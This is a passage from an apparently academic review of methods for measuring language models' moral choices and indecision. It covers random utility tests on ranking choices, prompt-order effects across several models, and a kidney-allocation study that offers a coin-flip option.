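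Each of the 60 choice sets was tested in three ways. In 36 sets, one ranking agreed with the majority choice on every pair. In 8, the language model followed that ranking at least 90 per cent of the time on every pair. In 13, some mixture of rankings could produce the model's choice rates.

The third test covers every random utility model, because each draw of the utilities puts the outcomes in some order. It therefore applies to the mixture with coin flips and to Thurstone's full law. For three outcomes, the condition is

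P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1

Every ranking with x above y and y above z also has x above z. If x is above y in 90 per cent of rankings and y is above z in 80 per cent, both are true in at least 70 per cent, so x must beat z at least 70 per cent of the time. With seven outcomes there are further conditions, so Wasson and colleagues used a computer to check whether some mixture of the 5,040 possible rankings matches the rates.

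The rates from a Thurstonian model with independent normal utilities must pass both the first and third tests, so such a model could match the observed rates exactly in at most 13 of the 60 sets. But an exact match is a strict standard, and the number of failures doesn't show how large they are. Rates of 99, 99 and 97 per cent come from a very decisive language model with a clear ranking, yet they fail the third test by one percentage point. A Thurstonian model could come close to such rates and still be useful.

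Swapping the order of the two options changed the ranking or the violations of transitivity in 26 of 30 comparisons across the five language models and six sets of acts. In one set, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast ranked physical harm as the worst violation in one order and the second least bad in the other. GPT-5.2 was the most stable, with the same results in both orders for three of the six sets.

Wasson and colleagues then averaged all twelve choice sets for each language model. Four of the five averages passed the first and third tests, and all four ranked violations of physical care as worst and violations of loyalty as least bad. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average could have come from a mixture of rankings, although none of its separate sets could have. For three of the language models, the average ranking didn't match that of any single set.

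Averaging across cells can make a mixture fit because a combination of mixtures is also a mixture. If every cell passes the third test, the average must pass too, but the average may also pass when every cell fails. This could be one reason the mixture of Chawla and colleagues did well on pooled counts, although the two studies used different language models and tasks. The possibility is another reason to fit mixtures within each cell.

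Wasson and colleagues also average over different acts, such as trapping stray cats and throwing rocks at cows. A language model could reasonably rank the principles differently when the acts change, so differences between the six sets aren't prompt noise. The reversals between orders are better evidence of prompt noise, because the acts stay the same. All the answers came without reasoning, and reasoning might have made the choices more stable.

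### Letting the language model choose a coin flip

Repeated forced choices measure indecision indirectly. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) also included indecision as a possible answer. They gave language models 14 choices between two patients who needed the same kidney and differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents.

In the version with only two options, 17.3 per cent of human answers went against the majority for that choice. For eight language models, which each answered the full set 60 times, the figures ranged from 0.2 to 6.2 per cent. The human answers came from many people, so the 17.3 per cent includes disagreement between people who may each have been certain, whereas each model's answers came from repeated runs of the same system. The higher human figure therefore doesn't show that people were more undecided.

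In another version, respondents could choose to flip a coin, which makes the comparison fairer because each person can express their own indecision. The language models still chose the coin much less often than people did, even Claude 3.5 Haiku, which chose it the most. Changing the third option to "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" affected some language models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but indecision remained rare. The wording of the third option is therefore another source of prompt noise.

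Dickerson and colleagues then trained four smaller open-weight models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people. None of the four had chosen the coin before this training, but all of them often did afterwards. Their indecision matched people's poorly. More than 60 per cent of their coin flips were on choices where the person had picked a patient, and they missed more than 75 per cent of the cases where the person had chosen the coin.

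A crossed design could test whether a language model's stated indecision matches its behaviour. The researcher would present each pair with and without a coin option, using the same wordings and orders. If choosing the coin reflects indecision, the model should choose it mostly on pairs where its forced choices vary between repeats of the same prompt. If it chooses the coin on pairs where its forced choices are always the same, the coin option may be measuring caution about the subject. If it rarely chooses the coin but its forced choices often vary, the coin option is failing to detect indecision that the repeats reveal.
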